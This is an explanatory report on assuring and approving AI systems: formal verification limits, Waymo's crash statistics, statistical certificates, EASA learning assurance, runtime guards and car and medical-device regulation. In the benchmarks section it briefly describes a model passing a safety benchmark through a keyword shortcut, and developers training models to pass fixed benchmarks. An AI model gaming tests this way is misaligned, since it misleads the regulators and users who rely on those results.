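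ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general chat service. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, this plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

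Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million and aim to produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. Under Ammann's call for applicants, teams would work in eight-week periods, and independent attackers would test the results of each period. These tests could find faults in the assumptions behind the proofs that no proof would reveal. ARIA is still recruiting, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for teams seeking £2.5 million to £3.5 million each.

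The programme has so far produced mostly research. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Some of those projects have closed and others are continuing. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses. ARIA says it is still building and testing the tools, and its programme page lists no AI system in service with a quantitative safety guarantee. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

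ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for moving the programme to cybersecurity. The critics' objections are also weaker in that field, because a computer program is much easier to model correctly than a patient or a pedestrian.

### Is complete verification impossible?

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims that complete verification is mathematically impossible, because no fixed formal verifier can certify every behaviour that complies with a policy once the behaviours are complex enough.

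The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because the program has to contain nearly all the information in the digits. In Hasan's theorem, *x* records an input, the AI system's output and the policy, and *P*(*x*) means that the output complies. The theorem concerns any fixed system of proof that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. When *n* is large enough, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

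*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*

To see why, suppose it could prove such a statement for *n* = 1,000,000. Someone could then write a program that searches all possible proofs, stops at the first one that proves such a statement, and prints its *x*. The program consists of a fixed set of instructions and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. If the instructions take a few thousand bits, the program prints a string that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

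The argument is sound, but the theorem is about proving both that the output complies and that the case is complex. A regulator needs proof only of compliance. Suppose a policy requires the output to end in an even digit, and the output is a million random digits. Anyone can verify compliance by looking at the last digit, even though nobody can prove that the digits are as complex as they seem. Hasan's conclusion that some complex, compliant cases cannot be certified therefore does not follow from the theorem.

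Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output, so that the verifier only has to check it. This can greatly reduce the verifier's work. But Hasan's definition already counts a case as certified if a valid proof of compliance exists, so if there were a limit, attaching the proof would not avoid it.

Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever produce a forbidden output. Any verifier for general programs must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer, answer "unknown" or never finish.

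These results still allow proofs about particular systems. Klein and colleagues proved the correctness of one kernel, and the collision-avoidance networks have a fixed number of units, so a verifier with enough time and exact arithmetic can determine whether each of the ten properties holds. An approval agency doesn't need a method that works for every program. It can ask each applicant for a proof about one system and refuse the application if there is none. The agency would reject some safe systems, but their developers could redesign them to make a proof possible.

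## Can a safety record stand in for a proof?

Thousands of driverless taxis already carry passengers in American cities, although nobody has proved that one will never hit a pedestrian. Waymo, a sister company of Google, defends its taxis with a safety record instead. It says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

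A record like this needs no formal specification or model of the world, because the cars met real drivers, weather and sensor faults. But it can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in a billion miles will probably not appear in 271 million miles of driving.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is

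(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left, the 95% upper bound, is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. The same calculation works for miles or hours.

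Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. People in the United States died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, its operator needs

*n* = 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes their estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

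Even a good fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and would have none only 5% of the time. A fleet with a quarter of the human death rate would still have slightly less than an even chance of having none. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 578 million.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers can take much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better fleet about 44, a gap only just large enough to rule out luck with 95% confidence.

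### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a much stricter limit for functions such as flight control: one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) takes this limit as a model for AI. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show that a system meets it. With 10,000 aircraft flying around the clock, the test would take 34 years.

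Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, made the classic argument that testing alone cannot show that software is this reliable. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on the same mailing list, compares RAND's conclusion with theirs. Simulation can run faster than real time, but the result depends on how closely the simulated flights match real ones.

Engineers can't easily avoid the problem by adding a backup, either. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate that is feasible to test. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But two programmers may make the same mistake on a difficult case, and showing that they haven't would again take billions of hours of testing.

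### Combining the record with other evidence

The usual reply is that an assessor usually has other evidence already, such as design reviews, simulations or a formal proof about part of the system. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the safety record, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has good grounds for choosing all those numbers. Conservative Bayesian methods require much less and assume the worst about whatever the assessor leaves unspecified.

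Suppose the prior evidence makes an assessor confident, with probability *c*, that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value *q*. The worst case is that a good system has a rate of exactly *q*, and that a bad one is only just above the acceptable limit *p*, where its faults are hardest to detect. After *n* miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within the limit is then at least

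*c*·e^(−*qn*) / [*c*·e^(−*qn*) + (1 − *c*)·e^(−*pn*)]

If *p* is the human death rate and *q* is a tenth of it, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about 76 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, instead of 275 million. One who starts at 50% needs 300 million, so weak prior evidence doesn't help.

For the aviation target, the assessor who starts at 90% would still need about 830 million hours of testing, or 95,000 years. Any feasible test would leave that 90% almost unchanged, so nearly all the confidence must come from the earlier evidence. The formula cannot show whether 90% was a reasonable starting point.

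For driverless cars, part of that evidence could come from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the test itself, and the simulated drivers may not behave like real ones.

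### What makes a record usable

These calculations assume that the next mile will be like the previous ones. A safety record from one operating domain is therefore weak evidence of safety in another. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, in places with little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only roads the company has already mapped.

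A system with a problem can also have a clean record. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. According to *Data*, an Arizona news report, federal records contained no incident related to freeway construction in Phoenix.

The record must include both the failures and the amount of use. American regulators require driverless-car companies to report crashes, but not mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) identified 41 crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars between 2021 and 2024 that were probably serious enough to report to the police. They could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published enough data on its mileage.

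A fair comparison group is hard to find. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but these include any contact with a person, vehicle or object. In 41% of Waymo's collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such minor collisions to the police, and they also leave about a third of injury crashes unreported.

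Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or the vehicles involved. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A company that counts every crash involving its cars must use the second rate for human drivers, or its own cars will look twice as dangerous as they are.

### What happens after an update

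Stable software is the hardest condition for an AI system to meet. Most of Waymo's published research pools the miles from all its software and hardware releases. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would leave too little data for firm conclusions, and that researchers have long pooled data on different manufacturers' emergency brakes.

Pooling makes sense for measuring how the service has affected road safety, but a regulator considering the next release needs to know how safe that release is. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between its last two reports, or roughly 4 million a week. If the company replaced its software every six weeks, its cars would drive about 24 million miles on each release. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on a release's death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate.

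How much of the old record carries over depends on what changed. A new menu on the passenger's screen should leave nearly all of it valid. A retrained neural network may behave differently in situations its developers did not mean to change. An assessor could use the conservative formula by treating the old miles as prior evidence and counting only the new release's miles in *n*. The developer would then have to justify the starting confidence *c*, for example by replaying past encounters through the new software.

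Waymo tests each new release against acceptance criteria instead of relying on its road record, and it sets out the argument for its process in a safety case. It also says that its crash statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is enough.

### Waymo's record by severity

The latest figures, which Waymo published in September 2026, cover Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

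| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | About 80 | About 440 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
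| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The intervals are approximate. They come from applying a standard method for rare events to the counts, and they treat the human figures as exact, so they account for chance variation in the counts but not for errors in the comparison.

Waymo estimates the human figures from police records and traffic data for the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it adds the 32% that it assumes people never report. This adjustment raises the human figure by almost half, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it.

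The size of the reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the area chosen. Compared with human drivers, Waymo has 90% fewer in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, although its own crash rates in the two cities are similar (0.67 and 0.86 per million miles). Most of the gap comes from the estimated rates for human drivers, which are 6.71 and 2.49 per million miles.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked an earlier part of the record by a different method. They read the federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles driven by driverless Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024. The crash rate was 68% lower than for human drivers (interval 60% to 75%), and the rate of nonfatal injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

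The study's method depends on judgment, and some of the crash counts were too small to be useful. For example, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate. That estimate was based on three crashes, and its interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. The study is a preprint, so other researchers have not yet formally reviewed it.

About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, which helps explain the low injury rate. Empty cars can't be the full explanation, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off fell by about as much as injury crashes.

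Infobae reports another objection: ordinary traffic includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with recent models over 25 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. This is good evidence against the objection about old cars, though the study was not independent of Waymo.

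The human benchmark also includes drunk and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend the comparison because it reflects how people actually drive, but add that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a system "safe". Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall figures can serve as public relations and make unusual failures seem less important. For instance, cars could have an excellent average record despite a dangerous fault around school buses if they rarely encounter one.

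IIHS president David Harkey accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he warns that federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries. The 95% reduction applies to that combined category, not to deaths alone.

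Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. According to *Data*, federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled. The death counts here even though Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, because the human figures also include crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09.

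A different comparison is more favourable to Waymo. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is a better match because it leaves out freeways and counts every vehicle in a crash. At this rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Their chance of being in one or none would have been only about 2%, but their chance of being in two or fewer would have been about 6%.

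A single extra crash could therefore decide whether the result passes the usual 5% test. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash up to the end of 2024, and *Data* reports one from June 2025 onwards, but neither covers January to May 2025. The record makes it unlikely that Waymo's cars are much deadlier than human drivers. It is consistent with their being much less deadly, but cannot yet show how much less.

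### Are test results enough before approval?

A new system has no record of public use, so a regulator may have to rely on tests. Many AI developers report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or cases. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that such results cannot assure a regulator that an AI system is safe.

A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because physics explains how the force depends on the change in speed. One crash test therefore covers many future crashes. In a drug trial, biology and chemistry similarly help researchers choose which kinds of patients to include. No comparable theory links a neural network's answers on a benchmark to its answers in use.

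Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In a small benchmark of six requests, all the dangerous ones happen to contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A model that refused every request containing "help" and no others would get full marks, but it would answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size predicts future behaviour. They want human oversight of all high-risk uses, although the experiments described earlier suggest that people often fail to correct a model's mistakes.

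The argument works well against hand-written benchmarks, but it is too broad. The rule of three needs no theory of why a system fails. If the toy safely handled 3,000 requests drawn at random from those children really make, its failure rate on such requests would be at most about 1 in 1,000. Insurers also successfully predict drivers' claims from past records, though nobody has a complete theory of human drivers.

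Random sampling fails when future cases differ from the sample, for instance because children discover a new game or someone searches for a request that works. Developers can also train their models to pass a benchmark that stays the same for years.

### Statistical certificates

Perl, who also co-wrote *Beyond Benchmarks*, and Levy offer regulators a more optimistic proposal. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system must work. The developer would then estimate the failure rate by sampling, and receive a certificate if the upper bound on that rate is within the limit. A third party could repeat the test without seeing inside the model, and would have to do so after every material update.

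The sampling uses RoMA. To test an image classifier, RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one image and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each. It then checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, rescaling them if necessary. If they do, it uses the curve to calculate how often the confidence would cross a set threshold. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many images and averages the results. It adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

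Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an emergency-braking system that must detect pedestrians. They adopt the aviation limit of one failure per billion hours and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. They report no measured failure rate for any braking system, so the example shows how a certificate would work but not that anyone could obtain one.

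The number of images alone makes the target impractical. With 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, Hoeffding's inequality requires

*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

A computer that processed a million images per second would need about 73,000 years, even without the altered copies. The target is also a rate per hour, while the test measures a probability per altered image, so somebody would have to work out how many images the system must get wrong before it fails to brake.

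The bell curve is meant to make rare failures measurable with fewer altered copies, but it has to be accurate far beyond the data. On a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average. A sample of 1,000 will typically contain only one or two values beyond three standard deviations on a given side, so a good fit to the sample is little evidence that the curve is accurate at six.

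Levy and Perl cite a comparison on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in which RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That is accurate enough to tell a 5% failure rate from a 10% one. But if the limit is one in a billion, an error of one percentage point is ten million times the limit.

They acknowledge that the guarantee breaks down when the values do not follow a bell curve, which often happened when researchers added typing errors to text for language models. They suggest narrowing the certified conditions until the values fit the curve. The certificate would then exclude the conditions in which the network behaves least predictably, which a car might still encounter on the road.

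The method also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, and checks whether small changes to them would cause errors. A network that missed one pedestrian in ten on clear, unaltered images could therefore still pass. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or unfair treatment either.

The requirement to publicly state an acceptable failure rate would be useful even without RoMA. To test a limit of 1 in 1,000, an agency could draw 3,000 new cases at random from the approved conditions, keep them secret from the developer, and check that the system gets every one right. This test would not assume a bell curve or require access to the model, and the agency could repeat it with new cases after each update.

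## How are AI systems approved for aircraft, cars and medical devices?

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices don't generally require a readable model or a mathematical proof for approval. They all accept other evidence, and aviation authorities have given the most detail about what it should be.

### Why ordinary software rules do not fit

Aircraft makers normally write software under a standard called DO-178C. Engineers begin with what the aircraft must do, break this down into requirements for each system and then each piece of software, and only then write code. For critical software, an inspector can point to a line of code and ask which requirement it serves. The developer must also show that tests based on the requirements exercise all of the code.

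A neural network breaks this chain. An inspector can trace every line of the program that runs it, which may be a few hundred lines of multiplication and addition. But the network's behaviour depends on the numbers it learned, and no one can point to a requirement that makes one of them 0.37 instead of 0.41. A test on a single image can run every line of the program, so running every line in tests is almost no evidence of how the network will perform in fog. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

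### Learning assurance

EASA's alternative is "learning assurance", planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the model meets its requirements and handles new data. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, sets out the details, but it is guidance and not yet law.

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. They go down one side from requirements to code, and up the other side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. EASA adds a second dip in the middle for learning, which turns the V into a W:

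1. The developer writes requirements for the AI component and defines its operating domain.
2. The developer collects, labels and prepares data that match this domain.
3. The developer trains a model and checks it against the requirements.
4. Engineers convert the trained model into the version that will run on the aircraft, and check that version too.
5. They put the component into the larger system and test the whole.

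The fourth step matters because conversion can change a model's outputs, for instance through the rounding errors described earlier.

The data requirements replace much of what an inspector would otherwise learn from the code. The developer has to record where each item came from, how people labelled it and how accurate it is, and protect the data from corruption in storage. The developer must also have separate data for training, tuning and the final test, though EASA may tolerate some overlap in less critical systems.

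The data must also represent the whole operating domain. For a camera, this includes weather, brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. For a system that listens to pilots, it includes their accents. If the model performs badly in heavy rain, the developer can exclude heavy rain from the approved domain, but the aircraft then needs a way to detect that it has left that domain.

Another objective, LM-04, asks for a limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data. Learning theory can provide one. Suppose a developer chooses one model out of *N* possible models by training on *n* independent examples. With 95% confidence,

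true error ≤ training error + √[(ln *N* + ln 20) / 2*n*]

Each of the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has about 13,000 parameters. If each parameter is stored in 32 bits, there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so ln *N* is about 288,000. With a million training examples, the square root comes to 0.38, so the formula guarantees only that a network with no training errors will be wrong at most 38% of the time on new data. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that such limits are usually too loose for large networks, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) points out.

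The developer can get a much tighter limit by testing the finished network on a million examples it has never seen. The limit then has to cover only one model, so ln *N* is zero and the margin shrinks to about 0.1 percentage points. That margin is still far too wide to show a failure rate of one in a billion. Christensen and colleagues report that EASA's latest draft splits LM-04 into two objectives, one for a theoretical limit in advance and one for checking the trained model.

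### Does EASA require transparency?

EASA requires explanations, but Issue 02 does not require a model that people can read from input to output. It defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how the system produces its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need details of the system's inner workings, while a pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to follow the system's advice. Issue 02 describes opening the black box "as much as practicable", which allows models that remain partly closed.

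The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. That would rule out most large neural networks, however well they performed in tests.

EASA limits the danger by restricting where developers can use AI. Aviation engineers grade software from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure would not affect safety. Under Issue 02, EASA will initially refuse learned components at grades A and B. It will accept models that learn from unlabelled data only at grade D, because the methods for checking them are less mature. Developers also may not lower the grade of items inside the AI component, as they can in conventional designs when backup systems justify it. EASA plans to revisit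 these limits as it gains experience.

### EASA's proposal and the missing standard

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment (NPA 2025-07) that would turn much of the guidance into formal specifications. EASA describes it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them under their supervision.

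The proposal would not allow an AI system to keep learning in service. According to Halldale, the developer would retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change. Operators would monitor performance in the meantime. The rule does not specify how much of the evidence for the old version still applies to the new one.

A second proposal, due in 2026, would write these general rules into the regulations for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the second proposal had not appeared by 10 September. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

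The industry standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), is also late. It is meant to give developers an agreed way to meet the regulators' requirements. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), is due in mid-2027.

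EASA is still widening its guidance, and in June 2026 it released a draft of Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) that adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and systems that operate with no person present. Until the rules and the standard are final, developers seeking approval must agree with EASA on suitable evidence for each project.

Proof is one of several options. EASA accepts that no finite set of tests can show that a model is correct across a very large range of inputs, which gives developers a reason to use formal verification where they can. Its conference paper also proposes that an AI tool may not need approval if something independent fully verifies its output. An AI system could then write a proof about an aircraft network if a trusted program checked the proof.

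### The FAA's approach

The American FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles and next steps, whereas EASA's concept paper lists numbered objectives that a developer can work through. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. Existing methods of approving a design suit learned AI better, because the version in flight is the same as the version inspected.

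The FAA can also write special conditions for an individual aircraft when its regulations do not cover a new feature. This lets a project go ahead before general rules exist, but the next applicant may not know what the agency will require. ED-324/ARP6983 could make the two authorities' approaches more similar, since regulators and companies from both sides of the Atlantic have worked on it.

### Runtime guards

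A developer who cannot show that a network is always right may still be able to limit the damage from its errors by adding a runtime guard. This is a simple component that monitors a more complex one and overrides it when it is about to leave safe limits.

Suppose a neural network uses camera images to steer and brake an aircraft on its way to the runway. A separate guard measures the distance to the next obstacle with a different sensor. If the aircraft moves at speed *v*, the guard needs *t* seconds to react and the brakes slow the aircraft at a rate *a*, it must take over before the distance falls below

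*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 10 metres per second, with a one-second delay and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. An inspector can check this calculation without knowing anything about the network. But the guard depends on its own assumptions. On a wet surface that halves the braking, the aircraft needs 60 metres, so a guard set to 35 metres would act too late.

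Guards work best when there is a simple safe action to fall back on. An aircraft can stop while taxiing but not in flight, so a backup used in flight must be able to fly it. A guard that triggers too easily may interrupt a system that was working correctly, and a pilot who sees many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms.

### A network with a safety net

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, take this idea further for collision avoidance. Their "safety net" stores every case in which a network is known to give the wrong advice. It covers two simplified, open-source systems inspired by early versions of the real ones: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

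Engineers first calculated the best advice for each situation on a grid of distances, angles, speeds and times. The resulting table serves as the specification, so the network is correct when it gives the same advice as the table. The method then has four steps:

1. Train a network on every entry in the table.
2. Run the trained network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Store each entry where they disagree in a list of exceptions.
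4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point and look for it in the list. If it is there, use the stored advice. Otherwise, use the network's.

The first step would be bad practice for most networks, because developers normally keep test data separate. Here the network never receives a new grid point, so it can safely memorise the table. After the third step, the combined system matches the table at every point. Checking every point formally proves this, and is possible because the set of inputs is finite.

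| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions to store | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the list | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

A mebibyte (MiB) is slightly more than a million bytes. Current flight computers have up to 512 MiB of memory, so both systems would fit. Computing each piece of advice takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an office workstation, and the aircraft needs only one per second.

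Storing more exceptions can make a poor network as correct as a good one, so the choice of network affects the system's size but not whether it passes. After an update, one computer could recheck every grid point in both systems in about half an hour at the reported speeds, although training took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 for VCAS.

The savings in memory are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table of at least 4 GiB (about four billion bytes) for a real collision-avoidance system, but the HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller. The safety net only has to return one piece of advice for each grid point, which fits in one byte. A plain table of the advice would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better storage would shrink the VCAS safety net to 20 MiB, but a plain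 table could also be compressed. For these two examples, an engineer could leave out the network and use a table in which anyone can look up the advice.

A network might become worthwhile at full scale, but it would have to be considerably more accurate. The complete ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, over 20,000 times as many as HCAS. At the same error rate, the list of exceptions for 40 networks would take about 2.2 billion bytes with the compact storage the researchers propose. That is four times the memory of current flight computers.

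The guarantee also applies only to the grid points. HCAS uses 41 values for each angle, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, so the system may round another aircraft's heading by up to 4.5 degrees. It assumes that both aircraft fly at exactly 200 feet per second. To cover the gaps between grid points, an earlier safety net by Damour and colleagues (2021) divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to prove agreement throughout each box. It stored the boxes where the verifiers could not prove agreement, but covered only one pair of speeds and one moment in the encounter.

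Christensen and colleagues argue that their method satisfies several of EASA's objectives, including LM-04, because there are no unseen grid points on which the network could do worse. This is their reading, not a decision by EASA. They also say a wrong collision advisory could be catastrophic. If EASA graded the component A or B for that reason, the agency's initial limit would exclude the network no matter how complete the proof was.

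The method works only if the correct answer is defined for every possible input, which is true of few AI systems. Even at only 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. Nobody can list them all, and if someone could write down the right answer for each, there would be little need to train a network.

### Cars

Car regulators also lack a complete table of correct answers, so they examine how the manufacturer manages safety and test the car in selected situations. UN Regulation No. 157, which countries in Europe and elsewhere apply, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The manufacturer must analyse what could go wrong and document how the design deals with it. The approval authority audits this work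 and the company's safety management, then has the car tested on a track and on public roads.

The regulation includes a simple model of a careful human driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If the simulated driver could avoid the crash, the automated system must avoid it too. An inspector can read and check this benchmark even if the system being judged is a black box.

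A separate UN regulation covers software updates. A manufacturer needs an approved process for managing them and must determine whether each update affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. In January 2026, a UN working group backed a draft regulation for automated driving in general. It would require a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests and monitoring in use. The full UN vehicle forum was scheduled to vote on it in June.

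Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and it commits an offence if it withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false safety information. Regulators can suspend or withdraw an authorisation after the vehicle is on the road. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

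The United States has no federal approval of this kind for cars. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags but include no test of how well software drives. A company can write a safety case, as Waymo has done, but no federal agency has to accept it before the cars carry passengers. Some states require permits, but the federal regulator acts mainly after problems appear, by investigating and seeking recalls.

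A software recall usually means an update. Waymo issued such a recall in December 2025 after some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The regulator does not approve the new version before its release, but it can investigate again if the repair fails. The quality of crash and mileage data is therefore especially important, but those data are incomplete, as the last section described.

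### Medical devices

The FDA checks most AI medical devices before sale, but usually through a less demanding process than the full approval described earlier. In this process, called 510(k) clearance, the applicant shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If the new device works differently, the applicant must show that it is as safe and effective as the existing one and does not raise different safety questions. For example, a company with a new program for finding strokes on brain scans might compare its accuracy with an older program's on scans that specialists have already labelled.

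This comparison doesn't require either program to be readable. It also makes it hard to introduce a transparency rule one product at a time, because a new black-box model can get clearance by matching an old one.

The FDA's public list of AI devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, and about three-quarters were for radiology. Most of the recent entries are probably black boxes, because programs that read medical images usually rely on deep neural networks. The list also includes older devices that use simpler methods. It doesn't record whether people can interpret a device's model, so nobody can calculate the exact share of black boxes from it.

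American law does reward transparency in one case. Under a 2016 act, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device, and so needs no FDA clearance, if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption does not cover programs that analyse medical images or signals, so it excludes most of the products on the list. A scorecard that uses facts entered by a doctor has a better chance of qualifying, but the FDA would then not have checked its accuracy.

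### Updating a device

Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some future changes to a medical device in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The company describes the changes it plans, how it will implement and test them, and what risks they could create. If an update stays within the plan, the company can release it without a new application.

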